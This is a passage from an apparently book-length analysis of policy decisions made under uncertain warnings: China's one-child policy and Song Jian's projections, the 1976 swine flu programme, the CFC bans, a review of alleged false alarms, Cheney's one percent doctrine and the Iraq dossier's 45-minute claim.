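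With no other conditions, the answer was simply to cut births at once to the level that would sustain the smaller population and wait one lifetime, until everybody born earlier had died. But this could leave too few workers to support everyone else, so Olsder and Strijbos required people of working age to make up at least a fixed share of the population at all times. Births then had to come down in steps. The higher the required share, the less the population could shrink in a given time. If the required share equalled the working-age share of a steady population, the population could not shrink at all.

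In 1975, Geert Jan Olsder described this work over a beer to Song Jian, a missile scientist visiting his Dutch university. According to Waning's *How the Chinese one-child policy sprouted by chance at the UT*, Olsder recalled that Song was immediately interested. The two met again in 1978 at a congress of the International Federation of Automatic Control in Helsinki.

Song had studied in Moscow and specialised in missile guidance. His patron was Qian Xuesen, the founder of China's space programme and a trusted adviser to Mao Zedong. UC Irvine's *Of Population Projections and Projectiles* (2010) quotes the anthropologist Susan Greenhalgh as saying that sociology and demography were "essentially demolished under Mao", while most defence scientists could carry on working. Song also had a computer, when few Chinese outside the military did. When Deng Xiaoping, who emerged as leader after Mao's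 death, wanted scientists to work on economic problems, Song was well placed to study population.

Greenhalgh (2005), in *Missile Science, Population Science*, argues that Song "boldly and arbitrarily" modified the Club of Rome's work to suit China. *Pixie Dust and Overpopulation* (2022), a Seneca Effect blog post defending *The Limits to Growth*, disputes the connection. The blogger searched the Helsinki proceedings and found neither Song's name nor a session on population growth. Olsder remembers meeting Song there, which is evidence that Song attended, though he was recalling it decades later.

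The blogger's objection that Song never built a world model is stronger. Song's equations did not include industry, resources or pollution. The mathematics resembled the Dutch work, and Song could have taken little from *The Limits to Growth* beyond the belief that growth had to stop soon.

### How Song's model worked

Back in China, Song put together a small team with Yu Jingyuan and the computer expert Li Guangyuan. Scientific contact with the rest of the world was so scarce that they rederived equations which Western researchers had known for decades. The model has two rules. Everyone who survives the year gets a year older:

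people aged k + 1 next year = people aged k this year × (1 − death rate at age k).

And women have babies:

births next year = b × the sum, over all ages k, of (women aged k × the share of childbearing that happens at age k).

In the model, b is the average number of children a woman would have over her lifetime at current birth rates. It is the only quantity in the model that a government can adjust.

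Song's team estimated that the population would replace itself if women had an average of 2.19 children each (b = 2.19). The figure is above two because slightly under half of babies are girls (48.7 per cent in the model) and some girls die before they can have children. If each woman has one child, 1,000 women have 487 daughters, of whom about 457 survive to replace them. Those 457 are in turn replaced by about 209, so each generation is a little under half the size of the one before.

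The total population takes longer to fall. In a hypothetical village, everyone lives through three life stages of equal length. The village has 300 old people, 700 adults and 1,000 children, half of each group female, and from now on every woman has exactly one child.

| Generations later | Children | Adults | Old people | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 700 | 300 | 2,000 |
| 1 | 500 | 1,000 | 700 | 2,200 |
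| 2 | 250 | 500 | 1,000 | 1,750 |
| 3 | 125 | 250 | 500 | 875 |

The village grows at first, because the large generation of children has yet to grow up and have children of its own. After two generations it has two old people for every younger adult.

### The projections

Song's team ran the model a hundred years ahead, from a population of 980 million in 1980. They kept b constant within each run and changed it between runs. Bacaër gives the results:

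| Children per woman | Projected population of China |
|---|---|
| 3.0 (the team's figure for 1975) | 4.26 billion in 2080 |
| 2.3 (the team's figure for 1978) | 2.12 billion in 2080 |
| 2.0 | Peak of 1.53 billion around 2050 |
| 1.5 | Peak of 1.17 billion around 2030 |
| 1.0 | Peak of 1.05 billion around 2000 |

According to *Challenging Myths About China's One-Child Policy* (Whyte, Wang and Cai, 2015), the team also said that China should have an optimum population of 700 million or less by about 2080, and that only a fertility rate closer to one child per woman than to two would achieve this. No population equation can produce such an optimum, because it depends on guesses about farm yields, diets and incomes a century ahead, and on a judgement about how well off people should be.

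Popular accounts have since misstated the conditions on the projections. According to China Daily's *Song Jian* (2011), Song concluded that China's population would reach four billion by 2050 if growth went unchecked. In the 1980 projections, the population did not pass four billion until 2080, and then only if women went back to having three children each.

### What the model left out

Song's team used sample surveys for the death rates, the ages at which women had children and the age structure in 1978, all reasonable starting points. The team's large assumption was that death rates and childbearing patterns would stay the same for a century, as would fertility once somebody had chosen a value for it.

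Even the starting fertility rate was uncertain. Song's team used 2.3 children per woman for 1978, while Whyte and colleagues put the rate at the end of the decade at 2.7 to 2.8. If the higher estimate is right, the gaps between Song's curves suggest that the projection for unchanged fertility should have been well over 3 billion, more than a billion higher than it was.

But Chinese fertility had fallen from nearly six children per woman around 1970 to under three by the end of the decade, one of the fastest declines ever recorded. Much of the decline resulted from a compulsory campaign called "later, longer, fewer". Women had to be 23 to marry in the countryside and 25 in cities, and had to leave at least four years between births. Urban couples could have two children and rural couples three. Local birth-planning workers tracked women's contraception and menstrual cycles, and pressed those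 who became pregnant without permission to have abortions.

The curves for 2.3 and 3.0 children per woman were a fair way to compare assumptions but a poor forecast of what would happen without a one-child rule, because they did not account for why fertility was falling or whether it would fall further as people became richer and better educated.

The model also left out enforcement, although lowering b from 2.3 to 1.0 in practice required a government to get hundreds of millions of people to comply. Fertility dropped in 1980, rebounded in 1981 and 1982, and fluctuated for most of the decade. The policy itself caused part of the rebound, because officials focused so much on the number of children that they neglected to promote late marriage. A new marriage law also made it easier to marry young. Song's team had held the ages of mothers fixed, but the average age at first marriage fell by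 about two years, which accounted for at least 16 per cent of the rise in fertility in 1981.

The model also held the share of girls fixed at 48.7 per cent. Many Chinese parents wanted a son, and under the one-child limit some aborted female fetuses. The sex ratio became extremely skewed towards boys. This made the model wrong even as a population forecast, because fewer girls would grow up to become mothers.

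The equations could have been used to predict ageing, because they track the number of people at every age. Anyone who ran them at one child per woman could have seen the coming shortage of workers. Olsder and Strijbos had required any solution to keep a minimum share of workers, but Song's projections, at least as Bacaër describes them, had no such condition.

### Did the projections change the decision?

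Li Guangyuan presented the results at a population symposium in Chengdu in December 1979. In January 1980 the team published them in an economics journal and argued for a one-child policy. They also sent the article to Qian, who forwarded it with a recommendation to the head of the birth-planning administration. In February the country's leaders set a ceiling of 1.2 billion people for the year 2000, and in March the *People's Daily* printed the projections. A commission of politicians and population specialists concluded in April that China needed a one-child policy to meet Deng's target for income per person. The policy became official in September.

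In this chronology, which Bacaër takes from Greenhalgh's research, analysis appears to have led to the decision. Greenhalgh concludes that Song persuaded the leaders that his solution was "the only way out", and that his science broke a "political logjam" over population. The publisher of Greenhalgh's *Just One Child* (2008) goes further, saying that a handful of aerospace engineers "hijacked" population policymaking.

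Whyte and colleagues note that leaders were already considering a one-child policy in 1978, the year Song began to work on population. Chen Muhua, the official in charge of tightening birth control, pushed for it, probably with strong support from Deng and from Hua Guofeng, then the Party's chairman. The number of birth-control operations rose from 21.7 million in 1978 to 30.6 million in 1979, and most of 1979 had passed before the Chengdu meeting. On this account, the leaders wanted faster growth in income per head, saw fewer births as a way to get it, and found a "scientific-sounding justification" in Song's work, which would make this a case of symbolic use.

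The two accounts are closer than they first appear. Whyte and colleagues cite *Just One Child* to explain why the policy came about. Greenhalgh treats Song's science as part of politics, and her main argument in *Just One Child* is that the regime needed to embrace science to survive. Leaders who needed to look scientific after the Cultural Revolution had their own reasons to welcome Song, a missile expert who made computer forecasts.

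Both accounts also fit Bacaër's summary that the leaders were convinced they needed stricter birth control but were hesitating over how strict to make it. Song's most likely effect was on how strict the policy became. The alternative was a two-child limit with a longer gap between births. John Bongaarts and Greenhalgh argued in 1985 that China could have approached or reached replacement fertility by enforcing such a limit. Song's optimum of 700 million ruled this out, since two children per woman would not bring the population down that far by 2080.

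The official ceiling of 1.2 billion did not clearly require a one-child rule. In Song's own projections, an average of 1.5 children per woman would have kept China below 1.2 billion permanently. An official might have argued that some couples would always break the rules, so a one-child rule was the way to get an average of 1.5. That is a reasonable argument about enforcement, but it does not come from the model. In 2000, China had about 1.26 billion people, which was above the ceiling.

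Olsder believes that the policy would have come without his conversation with Song, perhaps at another time or in a slightly different form. He has an obvious reason to hope so, but the evidence from 1978 and 1979 supports his view that stricter limits would have come anyway. It is less certain that the leaders would have chosen a limit of one child for nearly everyone. Whyte and colleagues say that the record of the decision is still unclear, and Greenhalgh relied partly on insiders' accounts. Minutes from early 1980 might settle the question if the Party released them.

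### The cost, and the births prevented

The Chinese government decided that one partner in every couple with two children should be sterilised and that every unauthorised pregnancy should end in abortion. In 1983, the worst year, doctors performed 20.7 million sterilisations and 14.4 million abortions, up from 7.9 million abortions in 1979, when the government was already enforcing earlier limits harshly. From 1984 it let most rural couples have a second child if the first was a girl. State employees who had an extra child could lose their jobs, and other parents paid heavy fines to get papers for the child's schooling.

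Chinese officials have defended the one-child policy by saying that it prevented 400 million births. Whyte and colleagues traced the number to a study done for the birth-planning commission in the late 1990s. The researchers drew a straight line through the birth rates of 1950 to 1970, extended it to 1998, and counted the difference between projected and actual births as births prevented. The total since 1970 was 338 million. Officials later raised the figure to 400 million and moved the starting date to 1980, which credited the one-child policy with the steep fall in birth rates during the 1970s.

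The straight line was also a bad guide. It implied 28.4 births per thousand people in 1998. In sixteen countries that had similar birth rates to China's in 1970 and no compulsory programme, the average had dropped to 22 by then. China's economy grew much faster than theirs, so its birth rate would probably have fallen further still. Basing the estimate on the line was much the same mistake as reading Song's upper curves as forecasts, because both relied on the assumption that fertility would hardly change unless the state forced it to.

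Not all demographers accept this criticism. Daniel Goodkind added Vietnam and India to the same sixteen countries and concluded that without birth regulations Chinese women would have had two children each on average since 1990. Science's *Analysis of China's one-child policy sparks uproar* (2017) reported that he also accused colleagues of having "link[ed] arms" to dispute the policy's effect. Wang, Cai and colleagues replied in *Is Demography Just a Numerical Exercise?* (2018). Goodkind's comparison covers all birth regulations, including those of the 1970s, so even if he is right, it does not show that the stricter rule of 1980 was needed. Whyte and colleagues point out that China's East Asian neighbours reached very low fertility through economic growth and voluntary family planning.

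The government ended the one-child policy in 2015, after officials had begun to worry about a shrinking workforce and an ageing population. The Jamestown Foundation, an American research group, notes that fertility stayed far below its earlier level after the repeal. According to Wikipedia's *Demographics of China*, state media put it at 1.09 children per woman in 2022, close to the rate Song had recommended. The population was 1.404 billion in 2025, three million fewer than the year before.

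## Swine flu, the ozone layer and the record of false alarms, 1974–1987

In the 1970s the American government acted on two scientific warnings before anyone could tell whether they were right. One, about a flu pandemic, was a false alarm, meaning a warning that led to action against a danger that proved absent or minor. The other, about damage to the ozone layer, was right. Officials also handled the ozone warning better, in ways that would have mattered even if it had been wrong.

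### Thirteen cases at Fort Dix

In January 1976, recruits at Fort Dix, an Army training camp in New Jersey, began catching flu. One of them refused to go to hospital, went on an overnight hike and died. On 12 February the Center for Disease Control (CDC), the federal public health agency, found that he and three others had caught a virus that normally infects pigs. It resembled the virus behind the 1918 pandemic, which killed about half a million Americans.

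*The Swine Flu Affair* (Neustadt and Fineberg, 1978), written at the request of a later health secretary, reconstructs what happened next from files and interviews. Doctors confirmed thirteen cases. Blood samples suggested that up to 500 recruits had caught the virus, so it was clearly passing from person to person. Hardly anybody under 50 would have antibodies against it. But investigators found no further spread around Fort Dix, at other Army camps or abroad.

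Flu specialists were already expecting a pandemic. The virologist Edwin Kilbourne wrote in the *New York Times* that same week that pandemics came every eleven years and that the next one was due soon. He based this on three outbreaks, in 1946, 1957 and 1968. Another theory held that old strains came back once enough people had been born since they last circulated, which also pointed to swine flu.

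The CDC's outside advisers on vaccines met on 10 March. Most of them later told Neustadt and Fineberg that they had privately put the chance of a pandemic between 2 and 20 per cent, though Kilbourne thought it very likely. Nobody argued for a figure at the meeting, because they saw such numbers as personal judgement and not science. The advisers agreed that manufacturers should make a vaccine and that the CDC should plan how to give it. Russell Alexander, a public health professor, asked at what point they would stop preparing to immunise everybody and store the vaccine instead, but according to a reporter who was there, nobody answered.

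Three days later the CDC's director, David Sencer, finished a nine-page memo that reached President Ford. It turned odds of between 1 in 50 and 1 in 5 into a "strong possibility". Sencer called the decision "go or no go", because drug companies had about two weeks to secure the eggs in which they grow flu vaccine. He set out four options and recommended that the government buy vaccine for the whole population, aiming to immunise 213 million people in three months for $134 million.

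The health secretary, David Mathews, heard the case on 15 March and asked a senior official for the probability of a pandemic, which the official said was "unknown". Mathews later explained that this had to mean more than zero, and that no politician could tell voters after a pandemic that the odds had seemed too low to act on. The same morning he wrote to the budget director that the 1918 virus looked set to return and that, according to projections, it would kill a million Americans that year. He seems to have doubled the 1918 death toll to allow for a larger population. His letter presented the pandemic as nearly certain, although a private guess five days earlier had put the probability at 2 to 20 per cent.

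Sencer denied that the CDC had caused this. In *Reflections on the 1976 Swine Flu Vaccination Program*, Sencer and Millar (2006) say that the agency deliberately played down 1918 and that one of Mathews's staff raised it with the White House. But Sencer's own memo listed the 1918 death toll as its second fact. Walter Dowdle, who ran the CDC laboratory at the time, recalls in *Influenza Pandemic Periodicity, Virus Recycling, and the Art of Risk Assessment* (2006) that nobody at the advisers' meeting thought the virus was as dangerous as the one in 1918.

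Ford's aides felt that he could not refuse. One expected the memo to leak if he did, and called it "a gun to our head". On 24 March Ford looked for dissent at a meeting of scientists that included Jonas Salk and Albert Sabin, the developers of the polio vaccines. He asked for a show of hands, and all the hands went up. He then offered to see anybody with doubts privately, but nobody accepted. One expert later regretted keeping quiet, and many assumed that Ford had already decided. The organisers had not invited Alexander. Ford announced the programme that afternoon.

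### Forty million injections

Vaccination began late, on 1 October. Manufacturers had refused to release the vaccine until the government accepted liability for side effects, and trials had shown that children needed two doses of a type of vaccine that was in short supply. Within two weeks, three elderly people died after being vaccinated at the same Pittsburgh clinic, and nine states stopped vaccinating for a few days. The deaths were probably a coincidence. A CDC official pointed out that 10 to 12 of every 100,000 Americans in their early seventies normally died each day, a figure that Neustadt and Fineberg thought the agency should have published beforehand.

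In November a doctor in Minnesota reported that a vaccinated patient had Guillain-Barré syndrome, a form of paralysis that is occasionally fatal. More reports followed, and the government suspended the programme on 16 December. By then more than 40 million people had received the vaccine, twice as many as in any earlier flu season but less than a fifth of the population. Only one person, in Missouri, had caught swine flu without a clear link to pigs.

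The first estimates put the risk of Guillain-Barré syndrome after vaccination at about 1 in 105,000, eleven times the risk without vaccination, and the risk of death at 1 in 2 million. Among 40 million vaccinated people, those rates would mean roughly 380 cases and 20 deaths. *Risk of Guillain-Barré syndrome after 2010–2011 influenza vaccination* cites a similar later estimate of about ten extra cases per million vaccinations.

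Hansen and Tickner report in *The precautionary principle and false alarms* (2013) that the swine flu programme cost the federal government over $100 million and the states about $24 million. More than 4,100 lawsuits followed, and the government paid $83 million in compensation.

### What Neustadt and Fineberg would have changed

Compared with doing nothing, Ford's gamble was reasonable. Schoenbaum, McNeil and Kavet (1976) polled experts about the likelihood and character of an epidemic, estimated that one could cost more than $6 billion without prevention, and assumed a 10 per cent probability. The expected loss was therefore about $600 million, so a $135 million programme was worthwhile if it could prevent about a quarter of the damage.

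But there were more than two choices. Schoenbaum and colleagues also found that offering the vaccine to everybody did not bring the greatest net benefit, and that a programme for adults aged 25 and over would pay for itself if more than 59 per cent of them accepted. Their paper came out on 30 September, the day before vaccination began.

Some of the scientists behind the swine flu decision resented having to give numbers for that study. Neustadt and Fineberg argue in their closing chapter, *Reflections*, that officials should ask for such numbers before they decide. When two experts give different probabilities, each has to explain why, and in doing so they reveal their assumptions. Otherwise an expert who expects a mild pandemic and one who fears an unlikely but deadly one can both vote for mass vaccination without noticing that they disagree. The chance of spread and the chance of severity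 also need separate figures. If the chance of a pandemic is 2 per cent, and the chance that such a pandemic would be as bad as 1918 is also 2 per cent, the chance of another 1918 is 1 in 2,500.

Sencer was proud of having given no numbers. Many doctors of his generation thought precise figures would mislead the public, and they had a point, since the figures would have been guesses. But Mathews turned "unknown" into a million deaths, and a range of 2 to 20 per cent would probably not have misled him more.

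Neustadt and Fineberg's second lesson is to separate the decision to prepare from the decision to act. The egg deadline applied only to making the vaccine, so Ford could have ordered it in March and decided later whether to vaccinate people. Waiting to decide would have saved little money, because the vaccine itself accounted for $100 million of the $134 million. But it would have spared people the side effects and protected the CDC's reputation, which the agency would need the next time it had to warn the public.

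The CDC objected that a stockpile would be too slow. The vaccine took two weeks to work, long enough for flu to spread through a city and travel across the country by plane. Kilbourne still defended immediate vaccination thirty years later, in *Influenza Pandemics of the 20th Century*. The programme's record partly supports him. Its vaccinators reached 6.4 million people in the second week of November, and at that pace 200 million would have taken about seven months. Neustadt and Fineberg argue that people work faster against a disease they can see, and report that leading sceptics in the states claimed they could have planned and finished the job within two months of a new outbreak. That may be true, but nobody had tried it, so waiting would also have been risky.

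The third lesson, drawn from Alexander's unanswered question, is that officials should agree, before starting, on what evidence would make them change course and what they would do instead. For swine flu, Neustadt and Fineberg suggest an automatic trigger, such as a second outbreak of a given size, for moving from storing the vaccine to using it. Writers on AI policy now call this an if-then commitment.

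The evidence that arrived in 1976 made little difference because American officials had never said what would count as a reason to stop the programme. Hansen and Tickner describe a British experiment in which researchers gave the virus to six volunteers, and four developed minor symptoms. The researchers concluded that a pandemic was very unlikely and mass vaccination unnecessary. American officials reviewed the programme in June and July, but as long as Ford's advisers told him that a pandemic was still possible, he had no grounds for changing his mind. *Useful Questions*, an appendix to *The Swine Flu Affair*, lists many questions to ask experts about the next pandemic threat. The only one that Neustadt and Fineberg wanted officials to put to every panel was what new information would change its advice.

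Sencer and Millar remained convinced that when people might die, it is better to err by doing too much than too little. This is sound advice for ordering a vaccine but weaker for injecting it into 200 million healthy people, because that also puts lives at risk.

### Spray cans and the ozone layer

In June 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland published a paper in *Nature* about chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the gases then used in refrigerators, air conditioners and spray cans. CFCs hardly react with anything. This made them safe to handle, but Molina and Rowland realised that it also meant nothing in the lower atmosphere would break them down. They would drift up to the stratosphere over many years, and ultraviolet light there would split off their chlorine atoms. Each chlorine atom (Cl) would then attack ozone (O₃) in two steps:

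Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂

ClO + O → Cl + O₂

The chlorine atom comes out of the second step unchanged, so it can destroy many thousands of ozone molecules. Ozone absorbs ultraviolet light from the sun, and a thinner layer would cause more skin cancer.

Chemists could study these reactions in a laboratory, and James Lovelock had already found CFCs in the air over the Atlantic, but nobody had observed any ozone loss. In 1976 the US National Academy of Sciences estimated that if releases continued at about their recent rate, they would eventually destroy about 7 per cent of the ozone layer, with a range of 2 to 20 per cent. Unlike Ford, officials considering a ban therefore had a published range with its main assumption stated.

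Governments began with spray cans, one of the largest uses of CFCs and the easiest to give up. Manufacturers could switch to cheaper propellants or sell pumps and roll-ons, and many customers had already stopped buying aerosols. The United States banned CFCs in most sprays from late 1978, with exceptions for essential uses such as some medical products. Canada, Norway and Sweden introduced similar bans. The bans did not cover refrigerators and air conditioners, which had no easy substitute for CFCs.

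If Molina and Rowland had turned out to be wrong, manufacturers could have gone back to CFCs with little harm done. Failing to act on a correct warning would have been much harder to undo, because nobody could remove the CFCs added during each year of delay, and the main ones stay in the atmosphere for roughly fifty to a hundred years.

The academy raised its estimate of eventual ozone loss to 16.5 per cent in 1979, then cut it to between 5 and 9 per cent in 1982 and between 2 and 4 per cent in 1984. American officials considered limits on other uses of CFCs but let the plan lapse, and world production began to rise again.

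In May 1985, Joseph Farman and two colleagues at the British Antarctic Survey reported that October ozone levels over their station had fallen by about a third or more since the 1960s. The models had not predicted this ozone hole because modellers had left out reactions on the surfaces of icy clouds that form in the extreme cold of the polar stratosphere. These reactions free much more chlorine to attack ozone.

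This complicates Neustadt and Fineberg's third lesson. A government that had promised in 1978 to lift its ban if the forecasts fell below, say, 5 per cent would have lifted it a year before scientists announced the hole. Tying the promise to ozone measurements rather than a model would have been safer, but it would also have allowed more damage before anybody acted.

Twenty-four countries signed the Montreal Protocol in September 1987. They agreed to freeze their use of the main CFCs and then halve it by 1999, with an extra ten years for developing countries. Scientists were still arguing about the cause of the Antarctic ozone hole, and the results of research flights, which firmly tied it to chlorine, came out only after the signing.

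The negotiators had planned for the treaty to change. Expert panels would review the science and the available substitutes at least every four years, and a two-thirds majority could then tighten the cuts for every member without a new treaty. The members used this power in 1990 to set a 2000 deadline for ending CFC production in richer countries, and in 1992 to move that deadline to 1996. A 2022 United Nations assessment projected that the ozone layer would return to its 1980 level by about 2040 over most of the world and by about 2066 over Antarctica.

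The first volume of the European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* includes the ozone hole, and Hansen and Tickner describe all the cases in that volume as warnings on which nobody took preventive action. Their description doesn't fit the spray-can bans, but it is a reasonable account of how governments treated the other uses of CFCs until 1987.

### Eighty-eight alleged false alarms

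Critics of precaution often say that governments waste effort on imaginary dangers. Hansen and Tickner tested this claim in the second volume of *Late lessons*. They searched the literature and interviewed experts to find cases that somebody had called an overreaction, and identified 88.

A case had to meet two conditions to count as a real false alarm. Regulators must have suspected a risk and taken measures against it. Later evidence must also have shown, with "high confidence", that the activity did not pose the suspected risk. Hansen and Tickner took this phrase from a scale used for climate science, on which it means a confidence of at least 67 per cent. They sorted the 88 cases as follows:

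| Judgement | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The risk was real | 28 | Destruction of the ozone layer |
| The evidence was still unsettled | 32 | Mobile phones |
| Regulators never acted on the alarm | 11 | The measles, mumps and rubella vaccine and autism |
| Critics had looked at only part of the risk | 7 | Nuclear power |
| Reducing one risk would have raised another | 6 | Nitrites in cured meat |
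| False alarm | 4 | Swine flu |

The other three false alarms were a cancer warning on the sweetener saccharin, the slow approval of irradiated food, and a decision to plant extra maize in 1971 because of a crop disease that did much less damage than feared. Hansen and Tickner conclude that false alarms are "few and far between" compared with missed warnings, and that fear of them is misplaced.

The 88 cases do not support so broad a conclusion, because they are not a sample of government regulations. Most come from a few works by people who thought that regulators overreact, so the review mainly shows how often those critics picked bad examples. If a government regulated something harmless and nobody complained in print, the case is not on the list. The missed warnings in the first volume are not a fair sample either, because its editors were looking for late lessons.

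The share of false alarms also depends heavily on the unsettled cases. Hansen and Tickner judged the risk either real or false in 32 cases, and four of these, or one in eight, were false alarms. If all the unsettled risks turned out not to exist, and regulators had acted on every one, the number of false alarms would rise to 36, or 41 per cent of the list. Genetically modified organisms are one of the unsettled cases. In 2016 the US National Academies found no evidence that the modified crops on sale were riskier to eat than conventional ones, which makes at least some of the restrictions on them look like a false alarm.

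Critics also complain about expensive rules against real but minor risks. Hansen and Tickner's definition leaves these out because it depends on whether the danger existed, not on whether the response did more good than harm. Some of the judgements about danger are also debatable. Their table lists the flavouring monosodium glutamate as a real risk, although American regulators class it as generally safe. Hansen and Tickner acknowledge that other researchers might sort the cases differently.

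Even a perfect count of false alarms about chemicals and consumer products would be a poor guide to technologies without precedent. Scientists could study saccharin for decades because people kept eating it, but they cannot study the effects of a technology that does not exist, and if governments ban it, the evidence may never arrive. Under Hansen and Tickner's definition, a needless ban on superintelligence could therefore never be confirmed as a false alarm. So neither side in the later dispute over how much evidence an AI law requires can use 4 in 88 as the chance of a false alarm.

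### Costly and cheap precautions

The warning behind the spray-can ban came true, but the ban would have been a good decision even if CFCs had proved harmless, because companies would only have reformulated some hairspray unnecessarily. Mass vaccination against swine flu needed a pandemic to justify it. If one had struck in the autumn of 1976, the vaccine would have saved many lives, but most Americans would still have been unprotected in mid-December. The vaccine would have helped more if the pandemic had come later.

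The main difference between the CFC ban and the swine flu vaccinations was that manufacturers could return to using CFCs, whereas an injection could not be undone. The ban was also cheap because substitutes were available for the first use that governments restricted. It reduced people's exposure to a suspected hazard, while vaccination exposed healthy people to a new one. A side effect that occurs in 1 in 105,000 people is unlikely to appear in a trial with a few thousand volunteers, but it meant hundreds of cases among the 40 million people vaccinated.

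Officials dealing with CFCs also had years between steps, partly through luck, whereas Sencer had only months to act on swine flu. But he could still have split the decision in two, ordering the vaccine in March and deciding later whether to use it. The order could not wait, and if no second outbreak came, the government would have been left with a warehouse full of unused vaccine.

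## Iraq and austerity, 2001–2013

In 1976 President Ford's advisers gave him no probability for the flu pandemic they feared. In November 2001, two months after the September 11 attacks, Vice President Dick Cheney gave a probability for a different danger but proposed that it should not affect what the government did. A year later the British government published a case against Iraq that left out many of its own analysts' doubts. After the 2008 financial crisis, politicians in several countries treated a rough statistical grouping as a limit that no government should exceed.

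### The one percent doctrine

George Tenet, the director of the CIA, had told Cheney that Osama bin Laden met Pakistani nuclear scientists in Afghanistan a few weeks before the attacks. The journalist Ron Suskind described the briefing in a 2006 book and read the passage aloud in a PBS NewsHour interview, *The One Percent Doctrine*. In Suskind's account, Cheney replied that even if there was only a 1 per cent chance of the scientists helping al-Qaeda to get a bomb, the government had to treat it "as a certainty, in terms of our response". He added that this was "not about our analysis".

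In the ordinary rule for weighing a warning, p is the probability of the danger, L the harm averted and C the cost of acting. Cheney's version replaces p with 1 as soon as p reaches 1 per cent:

Ordinary rule: act if p × L > C

One percent doctrine: if p is at least 0.01, act if L > C

If a threat has a 1 per cent chance of occurring, a measure to prevent it is ordinarily justified only when the harm would be more than 100 times the measure's cost. The doctrine treats the threat as certain, so the harm need only exceed the cost.

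Suppose a government faces 100 independent threats, each with a 1 per cent chance of being real, and can stop each one for $1 billion. If it responds to all of them, on average one threat will be real and 99 responses will be needless. There is a 37 per cent chance that none is real, a 37 per cent chance that exactly one is, and a 26 per cent chance that two or more are.

Responding to all 100 threats costs $100 billion. If a real attack would do $1 trillion of damage, the responses prevent $1 trillion of damage on average and are well worth the money, even though nearly all of them will look foolish afterwards. If an attack would do $20 billion of damage, they prevent $20 billion on average, a fifth of what they cost. An official following the doctrine would still pay for all 100, because the $20 billion of damage from an attack is more than the $1 billion cost of each response.

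The doctrine also removes the reason to investigate, because an official who will respond in the same way at 1 per cent and at 90 per cent has no use for the findings. Yet if investigators could reliably tell real threats from false ones for $10 million per threat, checking all 100 would cost $1 billion, and the government would then need only one response on average. It would spend about $2 billion instead of $100 billion.

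Cheney's statement about the Pakistani scientists was defensible. *Doctrinal Errors*, another interview with Suskind, published in The American Prospect, reports that Cheney asked for a new way to think about "a low probability, high impact event", which a nuclear bomb in a terrorist's hands would be. The burden of questioning the scientists and pressing Pakistan's government was tiny compared with the damage a nuclear explosion would do to a city, so the ordinary rule would have led to the same decision.

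In Suskind's account, as the Carnegie Endowment (2006) relates, Cheney extended the 1 per cent doctrine to the chance that Saddam Hussein, Iraq's dictator, might develop a nuclear weapon. The Iraq war cost the United States roughly $800 billion and killed many thousands of people. For a danger with a 1 per cent chance to justify the financial cost alone, it would have had to threaten $80 trillion of harm, about twice world output in 2003. Invading could also have caused a disaster, for instance if looters had sold Iraqi weapons to terrorists. If that had a 1 per cent chance too, the doctrine would have required officials to treat it as a certainty as well, and they would have had to both invade and not invade.

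The doctrine probably did not cause the invasion. Most officials thought it far more than 1 per cent likely that Iraq had chemical or biological weapons, so they did not need the doctrine to take the danger seriously. *Washington Monthly*'s *The One Percent Doctrine* (2006) notes that almost anything has a 1 per cent chance of happening, and that the Bush administration plainly did not treat every such threat as certain. Officials therefore had to choose which threats to act on, and the doctrine did not tell them how. The article concludes that the doctrine's real use was to justify ignoring unwelcome analysis. In the case of Iraq, it mainly made it easier to dismiss analysts who said that the evidence was weak.

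### The 45-minute claim

In Britain, the Joint Intelligence Committee (JIC), senior officials who turn raw intelligence into assessments for ministers, wrote on 15 March 2002 that intelligence on Iraq's weapons was "sporadic and patchy". On 24 September, Prime Minister Tony Blair presented a public dossier on those weapons to the House of Commons and called the intelligence behind it "extensive, detailed and authoritative". *What the Butler said* (Pullinger, 2004) sets the two descriptions side by side.

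More intelligence had arrived in between, but not enough to explain the change. The Butler Review's *Review of Intelligence on Weapons of Mass Destruction* (2004) is the main account of what happened. Lord Butler, a former head of the civil service, and four colleagues compared the JIC's assessments with the underlying intelligence, including reports the analysts had rejected, and then with the government's policy papers. This let them see at which step a doubt had disappeared.

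The best-known example is the claim that Iraq could use some of its weapons within 45 minutes:

| Version | What it amounted to | What had dropped out |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence report, late August 2002 | A third-hand report from an Iraqi military source about how fast munitions could reach army units | |
| JIC assessment, 9 September | Intelligence "indicates" that munitions could go from forward storage sites to units and be ready to fire within 45 minutes | How indirect the source was |
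| Summary of the dossier, 24 September | "We judge" that some weapons are deployable within 45 minutes of an order | The storage sites, and the fact that this came from intelligence about army units |
| Blair's foreword | Saddam's military planning allows for some weapons to be ready within 45 minutes | Any sign that this was a judgement |
| *The Sun*, 25 September | "Brits 45 mins from doom" | The short range of the weapons |

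The original report concerned battlefield weapons, such as shells, which could not have reached another country's cities. The JIC's assessment did not specify which weapons it meant, and the UK Government later tried to explain this omission in its *Government Response to the Intelligence and Security Committee Report* (2004). Elsewhere in the dossier, the government described Iraqi missiles that could reach Cyprus, where Britain has bases, and *The Sun* combined the two claims.

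Defence intelligence specialists under Brian Jones tried to restore the doubt. The Iraq Inquiry (2016), a much longer official investigation led by John Chilcot, who had sat on Butler's committee, also covered this episode. It quotes an earlier inquiry by the judge Lord Hutton, who found that the specialists thought the wording too strong. They wanted to keep the claim but replace "we judge" with "intelligence suggests", and their superiors kept the original wording.

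Butler's committee explained how careful officials could produce such a document. The JIC had written its 9 September assessment to help the armed forces plan, and had therefore made its judgements "precautionary". A commander who may have to send troops into Iraq should assume that the enemy can fire chemical shells quickly, because underestimating the threat could get those troops killed, but a member of Parliament deciding whether to support a war needs to know how likely it is that the shells exist. The drafters of the dossier took judgements written for military planning, shortened them, ran separate points together and dropped the caveats.

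The dossier's drafters also left out the JIC's uncertainty about how much of the nerve agents sarin and VX Iraq could produce, the Iraq Inquiry recounts. The JIC was unsure how much Iraq had of the chemicals needed to make them. The JIC itself had earlier left out some doubts. One intelligence report suggested that most of Iraq's leaders were not convinced they would be able to use chemical and biological weapons at all. The JIC's 9 September assessment did not mention this, "even if only to dismiss it", as Butler put it in a passage the Iraq Inquiry quotes.

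The pattern partly resembles the certainty trough, since Jones's specialists worked close to the raw intelligence and had more doubts than the ministers who used it. But Richard Dearlove, the head of the Secret Intelligence Service, did not share those doubts, even though his service's agents had supplied the 45-minute report. He told the Iraq Inquiry that he had been happy with the dossier, given what the service believed at the time.

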